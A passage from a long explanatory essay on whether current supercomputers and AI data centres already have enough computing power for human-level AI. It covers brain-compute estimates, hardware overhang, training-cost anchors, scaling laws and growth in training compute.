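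Lux, which the American government commissioned partly for AI research, entered the TOP500 at No. 14. It allows a fairer comparison because its 8-bit figure of 20 exaflop/s is also a theoretical peak. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so Lux equals about 10,000 H100s. The two largest AI sites have about 210 times as much capacity as Lux.

### What limits further growth

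Memory was among the components that other buyers struggled to get in 2026, according to ITPro. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to the processor so that it can fetch data quickly. Each of the more than 4,000 AMD processors in Lux has 288 gigabytes of this memory and is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A site with a million H100-equivalents would need about 400,000 of these processors, with 115 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total. That is ten times the size of the equations that filled most of LineShine's memory in its Linpack run. So far the shortage seems to have affected who gets the hardware more than how much the world produces, since AI chip sales kept rising steeply while the number of new supercomputers fell.

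Electric power may be harder to increase. The world's AI chips already needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030 and projected a leading system with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought manufacturers could probably make the chips and investors could probably find the money, but no existing industrial facility uses that much power. If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 9 gigawatts around mid-2029, a year earlier than they projected.

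Companies could avoid needing such a site by spreading one training run over several campuses. This relieves the local power grid, but the campuses have to exchange data over long distances. It also does not reduce the total electricity the chips use.

Spending is growing almost as quickly. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip including its share of the other equipment. The system projected for 2030 would cost $100,000 per chip, although each chip would be ten times as fast. Qazinform reports that SpaceX has announced plans to invest more than $74 billion in two computing campuses. Spending on this scale can continue only while investors expect AI to earn the money back, so a year of disappointing AI revenue could slow hardware growth even if chips and power were available.

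### Who holds the hardware

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the AI supercomputer capacity in their dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as the share held by public institutions fell. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%.

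Most leading AI developers rent their chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the large owners. Even rivals rent to each other. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the original Colossus and Anthropic as its user. A university can rent chips too, but only as many as it can pay for. At the rate paid for Colossus, a million H100-equivalents would cost $35 billion to buy.

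Access on this scale makes a large difference to whether existing hardware is enough. Training the invented 10^26 FLOP program once would take LineShine 105 days at its 16-bit peak, and a hundred attempts would take 29 years. A site with a million H100-equivalents, also at its peak, would need 28 hours for one attempt and 116 days for a hundred. A company with such a site could fail many more times while looking for the right software than a researcher with the same ideas and a share of a public supercomputer. Hardware may therefore already be sufficient for a few companies while it still holds back everyone else.

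## The case that existing hardware is already enough

The claim that only software is missing starts from the human brain. A brain fills about 1,500 cubic centimetres and runs on about 20 watts, and people use it to prove theorems, design chips and write programs. If we knew how much calculation a computer needs to do the same work, we could check whether large enough computers exist. In steps, the argument is:

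1. With the right program, a computer could do any intellectual task that the human brain can do, using at most X operations per second.
2. The most powerful computers perform more than X operations per second.
3. Therefore the hardware to run such a program exists, and what is missing is the program.

Good's argument about machines that design better machines then leads from the program to self-improvement.

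The second premise is easy to check once X has a value, so most of the work has gone into estimating X. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s in *Brain performance in FLOPS*. LineShine's Linpack speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s falls inside that range, so whether the argument succeeds depends on which estimate is used.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

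The best-known value comes from a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot-vision programs already did similar work, which gave him a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computer instructions. The calculation has four steps:

1. The retina sends its results to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
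2. The retina handles about ten of these million-point images per second, which makes 10^7 detections per second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^7 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^5 × 10^9 = 10^14 instructions per second.

An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, so this figure is only roughly equal to 10^14 FLOP/s.

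The last step is the weakest because the result depends on what one scales by. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply by only 1,000 and give 10^12. He checked his result against the chess computer Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of the estimated power and played about as well as Garry Kasparov. The check works only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, a fraction Moravec considered plausible but did not measure.

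Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so it holds only if programmers find out what those groups do.

In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because a machine costing tens of millions of dollars had more valuable uses than imitating one person. He therefore predicted that human-like robots would arrive in the 2020s, when he expected the same computing power to cost about $1,000.

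### Later estimates

In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second, and most fire far more slowly.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, considered a different approach in 2008. They asked what it would take to emulate a brain, which means copying its parts and letting them interact as they do in the original. Researchers would not need a theory of intelligence for this, only a detailed scan and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. The cost depends on how much detail the copy needs. AI Impacts gives their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible:

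| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires and the changing state of its connections | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the currents, voltages and ion channels in each cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10^25 |

The most thorough study is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

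Carlsmith's first method, which he trusts most, is to count signals between neurons. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Modelling the effect of one arrival takes perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each of the 10^11 neurons fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range. Carlsmith thinks this range probably covers learning too. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread slowly through the tissue, to add little.

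Like Moravec's, his second method starts with a part of the brain that computers can partly imitate and scales up to the whole brain. The retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, although they may use far more than the task requires.

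Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network that handles ten pictures per second, about as many as a person can recognise, needs 10^10 FLOP/s. If this task occupies 0.1% of the brain's capacity and fully matching people at it would take 100 times as much computation, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^10 × 100 × 1,000 = 10^15 FLOP/s. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the study, Carlsmith calls his values for these two factors "very made-up".

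The third method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If every FLOP erased at least one bit, an ordinary computer running on that power could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain need not work like an ordinary computer, so this is not a strict upper limit on what a computer would need to match it. Several experts were still confident that the true requirement is far lower.

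The fourth method compares how much information moves around in brains and in computers. Carlsmith reports two results without having checked them.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, with Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, with neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
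| Communication | 10^14 or less; 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In Carlsmith's personal judgment, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

Carlsmith asked how much computation is enough to match the brain, which is easier to answer than how much is necessary. An old bridge shows that its steel is enough to span the river, but a better engineer might have used less. Even if Carlsmith is right about the brain, the minimum could be well below 10^15 FLOP/s.

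### When supercomputers passed the estimates

The fastest listed supercomputer has passed five of these powers of ten since 2000.

| Linpack speed | First No. 1 system to reach it | Date | Estimate at or near this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | BlueGene/L | June 2005 | Moravec |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | Roadrunner | June 2008 | Carlsmith, central value |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | K computer | November 2011 | Kurzweil (2 × 10^16, passed in June 2013) |
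| 10^17 FLOP/s | Summit | June 2018 | Carlsmith, top of the range for signals between neurons |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Frontier | June 2022 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neural network |

AI hardware has reached higher speeds, though only in 16-bit arithmetic and at theoretical peak. The two largest AI sites of November 2026 have a combined speed of 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought that matching the brain's abilities was unlikely to require even half that much. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 add up to 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, enough in theory for Sandberg and Bostrom's second level. The third level would take about 500 times as many chips.

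Human-level AI did not appear when supercomputers reached any of these speeds, which refutes the simplest forecast, that it would arrive as soon as the hardware did. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level machines around 2010. The Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002.

The lack of a self-improving AI so far does not refute the numbered argument, because the missing program is part of that argument. But it could also mean that the value of X is too low. The delay is a bigger problem for low estimates than for high ones. Someone who accepts 10^14 has to explain why nobody found the program in the 21 years after BlueGene/L passed that mark, while someone who accepts 10^18 has to explain only four years. One possible explanation is that hardly anyone tried, since the owners bought these machines for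 scientific and military simulations, as Moravec had foreseen.

Small animals offer a better test, because almost any computer can do enough arithmetic to simulate their nervous systems. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, some models reproduced specific behaviours, and a single graphics processor could simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

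No one has yet fully simulated the worm using the simple neuron models behind the estimates of X. This supports the claim that something other than hardware is missing, but it also weakens those estimates.

### Hardware overhang

If computers keep getting faster before anyone develops the software for powerful AI, surplus computing capacity builds up. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. A great many systems could then soon follow the first, if the owners of the hardware make it available to run them. If the software comes while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful systems would be rare.

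*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a version of the hardware argument that forecasts when human-level AI will arrive. Computing power beyond that of a brain becomes cheap within a few decades, someone probably writes the software within two decades after that, and human-level AI arrives before 2060. The "singularity" is the period of very rapid change that might follow, and the timing of the software affects how abrupt that change is.

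Critics usually attack the second step, because having fast hardware does not mean anyone knows how to write the program. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) gave them some support, noting that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He and Shulman suspected a serial bottleneck. Some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, and experiments take time, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot do what 1,000 people can do in ten.

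They then compared a hardware limit with a software limit. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its developers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the limit, computers will have kept improving long after passing the level of the brain, so the developers could run many copies, or faster ones, as soon as the first one works. Sandberg concluded that an early transition would be gradual at first and a late one sudden, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

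If a human-level program needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Roadrunner could have run one copy in June 2008. LineShine could run about 2,200 at its Linpack speed, and the two largest AI sites could run 2.1 million at their 16-bit peak. These counts depend heavily on the assumed requirement. If the program needs 10^14 FLOP/s, those two sites could run 21 million copies, but if it needs 10^21, they could run only two and there is hardly any overhang.

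Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar case in 2012 under the name "computing overhang". They argued that copies of the software could spread across the available hardware until AI systems outnumbered people. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom also wrote that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first AIs at far more than human speed. Running more copies is easier than running one faster, however, because extra hardware speeds up a single mind only to the extent that its thinking can be split into parts that run at the same time.

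An early transition could also come with an overhang if training the system takes much more computing power than running it. The computers that trained the system could then run many copies of it straight away, as LineShine could in the invented example from the first section. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that a project limited by hardware would have little left over, which is true if running the system takes most of the computing power.

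People have drawn opposite policy conclusions from the idea. Sandberg listed deliberately slowing Moore's law among the possible precautions against a sudden late breakthrough, but asked who would want to do it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner is likely to make the transition slower, because less spare computing power is available. Altman's argument works only if the surplus is still small enough to avoid.

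### A human-level system on a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks the hardware surplus is already enormous. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75% chance that, three years after the method for building such a system became widely known, one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 would be enough to run it at human speed. In June 2024, after correcting parts of the argument, he said he still held this view.

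Byrnes started from the lower end of Carlsmith's signal count, with 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses per second and 1 FLOP for each. He argued that even this is far too high, because it estimates the computation needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes far more computation. Similarly, a program that used the brain's learning method directly could skip most of what neurons do. Byrnes guessed that this saves a factor of about 100, but did not derive the number. He treated 10^14 FLOP/s as a very cautious upper limit.

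The graphics card he had in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600. It comes close to the hardware Moravec predicted for the 2020s. By Kurzweil's estimate, it is 240 times too slow to match the brain, which he had expected a $1,000 computer to do by 2023.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a much higher requirement. The median forecast among 108 people was that a system at human parity would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers this at least 3,000 times too high, but he notes that Metaculus sets a lower standard for human parity than he does. A very large system built with familiar methods might meet that lower standard by brute force, which would take more hardware than a cleverer design.

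He is most doubtful about the software, because researchers might build a working system without discovering one of the principles that make the brain efficient, and make up for it with thousands of times more computation. If he is right about the gaming computer, Altman's argument for moving quickly has lost most of its force, because people already have the surplus computing power at home.

### The cost of finding and training the program

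A computer that can run a capable system may be far too small to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. He describes the need for training hardware as a more specific version of the old objection that hardware is useless without software. Training turns computation and data into programs that nobody knows how to write by hand, so an apparent lack of software may be a lack of computing power for training.

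Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, and then to copy the result. Actual ratios could be very different. Byrnes points out that raising a person to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of adult work. For AI, he cites an estimate by the analyst Holden Karnofsky that the corresponding ratio might be several hundred million.

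Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his figures in 2020 to estimate the cost of training a system that would transform the economy. Her report compares several reference points, or anchors. The lowest is the computation that one brain does while growing up, which is 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest is the computation done by all the nervous systems in human ancestry. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system doing about 10^4 FLOP/s, as in a tiny worm. Over roughly a billion years, this comes to about 10^41 FLOP.

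LineShine could supply the first amount in 25 hours at its 16-bit peak, but the two largest AI sites would need about 1.5 trillion years to supply the second. So whether existing hardware is enough to produce the program depends almost entirely on which comparison is more accurate.

The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation needed to find a good way to learn, because a baby inherits a brain that evolution has already shaped for learning. The evolution anchor includes that computation but assumes that engineers would search as wastefully as evolution did, although they can measure what went wrong and change it on purpose. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5% of the weight in her forecast and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, which extrapolate from the amount of training that existing neural networks need.

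A defender of the hardware argument could reply that emulation avoids the search, because a scanned brain already contains what its owner has learned, but scanning a human brain in that detail is far out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron mapped. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

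A map of the connections would still not show how strongly each one acts or how each cell responds. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is still an unsolved problem, and that no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The main obstacle to emulation is therefore a lack of data about brains, which neither faster computers nor better programmers can supply on their own.

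### Memory and bandwidth

The estimates so far count only arithmetic, but a computer also has to store the system's information and retrieve it fast enough. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication were adequate, and warned that his figures cannot be used to determine whether any particular machine would be enough. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich in which storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between processors are now the main hardware limits on simulations of mammalian brains, ahead of processing power.

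Memory limits the number of minds a machine can hold far more than arithmetic speed does. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. An RTX 4090 nearly reaches his target for arithmetic but has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so storing one brain would take more than 4,000 cards. LineShine's peak 16-bit speed is enough for 110,000 minds at 10^14 FLOP/s each, but the 11 petabytes of memory it filled in its Linpack run would hold only 110 separate minds.

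Copies of the same program would need less memory, because they could share one set of learned numbers and store only their recent memories separately. A single copy might also need much less than a byte per synapse. Byrnes argued that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge found in a large language model, and that this knowledge compresses to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all of that about 100 times per second.

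Byrnes later called the 10-gigabyte figure shaky, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card can hold and cuts the number of complete readings to ten per second. Ten may be plenty, because a person probably uses only a small part of what they know at any moment. But the memory estimate is very uncertain, since one reader's comment changed it tenfold.

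Compression might also require more computation. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, suggested that the brain may spread its knowledge over so many synapses because this saves computation. Byrnes replied with a rough comparison in which, at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of the cortex would use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP on a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. The language model GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP on a training step, which he treats as roughly equivalent. On those figures, GPT-3 is more compact and also uses less computation, but the comparison depends on how much thinking one believes a training step involves.

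### Whether there is a threshold at all

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the whole method because he thinks the computing power AI requires depends on how much its builders know about cognition. The more they know, the less computing power they need, so no single number of operations per second is the threshold for sufficient hardware.

Human-level AI becomes possible once the available computing power reaches the amount required, which depends on what researchers know about how to build it. Charts of supercomputer speed show the available power. Estimates of the brain's computing power show, at best, how much someone would need if they knew how to build a brain-like system, which nobody does. With today's knowledge, the requirement could be a thousand times higher than the brain estimate, or already lower.

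Yudkowsky compares the brain estimates to an argument about electricity. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI should have arrived when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy so differently that the comparison is useless for forecasting, and he thinks the same is true of comparing how much arithmetic they do.

This undercuts the argument that hardware is sufficient because LineShine exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s. If the brain estimate is correct, that speed shows at most that a sufficiently capable program could run on the machine. Today's researchers might not be able to find that program, and might need a far larger machine to run the less efficient one they know how to build.

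Confident claims that hardware falls short have the same problem. The 10^22 FLOP/s for a detailed emulation and the 10^41 FLOP for repeating evolution are what two particular methods would require, and a better method might need far less. Yudkowsky is sure that a mind can run on less computation than the brain uses. A neuron can take at most a few hundred steps per second, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel. A processor that takes billions of steps per second in sequence can imitate parallel work, but parallel hardware generally can't imitate fast sequential work. Byrnes expects a smaller reduction because, in his experience, proposed improvements on the brain's design usually turn out to be either worse or things the brain already does.

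The brain estimates are still useful even if Yudkowsky is right. An upper limit of 10^15 or even 10^21 FLOP/s counters the claim that human-level AI would take an impossible amount of hardware or electricity. It isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because that also depends on how quickly R(K) falls. Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people might eventually get AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, after another hundred or perhaps a thousand years of learning how. If so, home computers have been powerful enough to run AGI for three decades.

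## The case that computing power sets the pace

Even if a human-level program could run on a home computer, someone would have to find it. People who hold that computing power sets the pace of AI think researchers find good methods only once they have machines fast enough to try them on. Moravec, who also holds this view, used his estimate of the brain's computing power to work out when hardware would be sufficient, and the history of AI to argue that new abilities arrive about as fast as researchers get faster computers.

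### Thirty years at one MIPS

By Moravec's account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). Computing became cheaper, but the money available for each machine fell just as quickly. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) puts the price of an AI researcher's computer at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s.

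By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost $1,000, and laboratories had no reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on, each fall in the price of computing gave them more speed. A typical AI program ran at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and *AI's Sudden Boil* continues the series to 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Moravec matched these speeds with what programs could do.

| Speed | What programs could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot against a mottled background |
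| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey in a moving image; read most printed text |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road; transcribe continuous speech with a vocabulary of several thousand words |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |

In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so the proof would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

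Chess programming, by comparison, never went through the 1-MIPS period, because IBM, Control Data, Cray and other manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Programs improved steadily from a beginner's level in 1956 to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997. Moravec credited this improvement to a handful of good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

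The economist Robin Hanson doubted that these examples were typical. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they expected those fields to need fast computers. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program, and nothing in Moravec's history showed that faster machines would help there. Moravec answered that intuition takes trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge, which left open where the knowledge would come from. There is now a better answer, because training a language model uses compute to extract from text the kind of knowledge that those researchers were trying to write down by hand.

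Hanson also asked whether funders should dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec responded with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. Human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, a millionfold increase, and the price of computing halves every year. Since a million is about 2^20, the researchers succeed in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them gives each of the others eight times the computing power and saves three years. With only ten left, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but Moravec did not believe ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

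Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of 1998, when it was scarce, but he never claimed that hardware was all that mattered. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, his estimate for a human brain.

### The bitter lesson

Two decades later, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) drew a broader conclusion from the same kind of history. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed. The best way to improve a program then seems to be adding what they know about chess or speech, and this does help at first. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computing becomes much cheaper, and a simpler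 method that can use the extra power overtakes theirs.

In chess, programs designed to capture human understanding of the game lost to deep search, which examines enormous numbers of possible continuations. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, entries based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later went further in the same direction. Vision researchers used to program computers to look for edges and simple shapes, but modern networks learn what to look for from examples.

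Sutton identified search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. Both are algorithms, and someone had to invent the particular versions that won. His lesson is about which algorithms win. It does not make algorithms unimportant, since a supercomputer running a bad search method would still play bad chess.

His examples are also less clear-cut than the lesson. Deep Blue used a large database of openings and endings, and grandmasters helped its developers tune how it scored positions. Sutton acknowledged that modern vision networks still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image. Researchers seem to have kept human knowledge where it was general enough not to hinder scaling up.

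### Scaling laws

Experiments can show how much a given amount of extra compute improves AI, which history cannot. The usual measure for language models is the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token (a word or word fragment) that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

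Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential measurements of scaling in language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the parameters, the data or the compute, provided the other two were not limiting it. The loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. Changing a network's depth or width had little effect if its total size stayed the same.

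Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and to use only 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. They fitted this equation to the results:

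L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the penalty for limited data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

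Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The equation gives it a loss of about 1.937, the sum of a constant 1.69, a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163. Ten times the compute would allow both parameters and data to grow by a factor of about 3.16. The size penalty would then fall to 0.056 and the data penalty to 0.118, for a loss of 1.865. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean, e^−L) would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.051, compared with 0.072 for the first.

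The exact numbers are uncertain. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the equation to data they reconstructed from the paper's charts and got different constants. With those constants, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053. Loss is also an indirect measure of ability. A small improvement in average prediction can include a large improvement at arithmetic or programming, and the equation does not specify which skills improve.

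Scaling laws are still the best evidence that compute causes progress, because the experimenters kept the basic method fixed and changed the scale. But the same research shows the value of a better method. Chinchilla used roughly as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. DeepMind's researchers had to train hundreds of models to find this better use of the same compute.

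### New ways to use compute

The laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to make it useful, a stage called post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training.

This changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, such as a mathematical question with a known answer, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the more successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten, though this varies by benchmark.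 In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now needs $20 million of pre-training.

Reasoning models also gave developers a way to use more compute after training. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, solved 12% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. Its reasoning model o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, a gain that came with a change of method. Using up to 1,000 times as much inference raised o1's score further. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts gave 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts gave 93%.

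These developments fit Sutton's lesson, since reinforcement learning and repeated attempts are forms of learning and search. They also show why compute and algorithms are hard to separate. The new training method gave developers more reason to spend heavily on post-training, but they could not have made much use of the method without the compute.

### Training compute since GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. OpenAI and most of its competitors no longer publish these figures, so the estimates rely on clues such as a model's cost, its size and the number of chips.

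| Model | Released | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (speculative) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Training xAI's Grok 4 took more compute than any other training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. It took about 25 times as much as training GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier, so the record for training compute grew by a factor of about 4 a year. The speed of the No. 1 supercomputer has grown by a factor of 1.38 a year since 2013. LineShine would need almost a year and a half at its 16-bit peak speed to repeat Grok 4's training, while the two largest AI sites together would need under three days at their 16-bit peak.

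Most of the growth in training compute now comes from larger budgets, not from the cheaper computing Sutton expected. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, increasing training compute fivefold in a year requires nearly four times the spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

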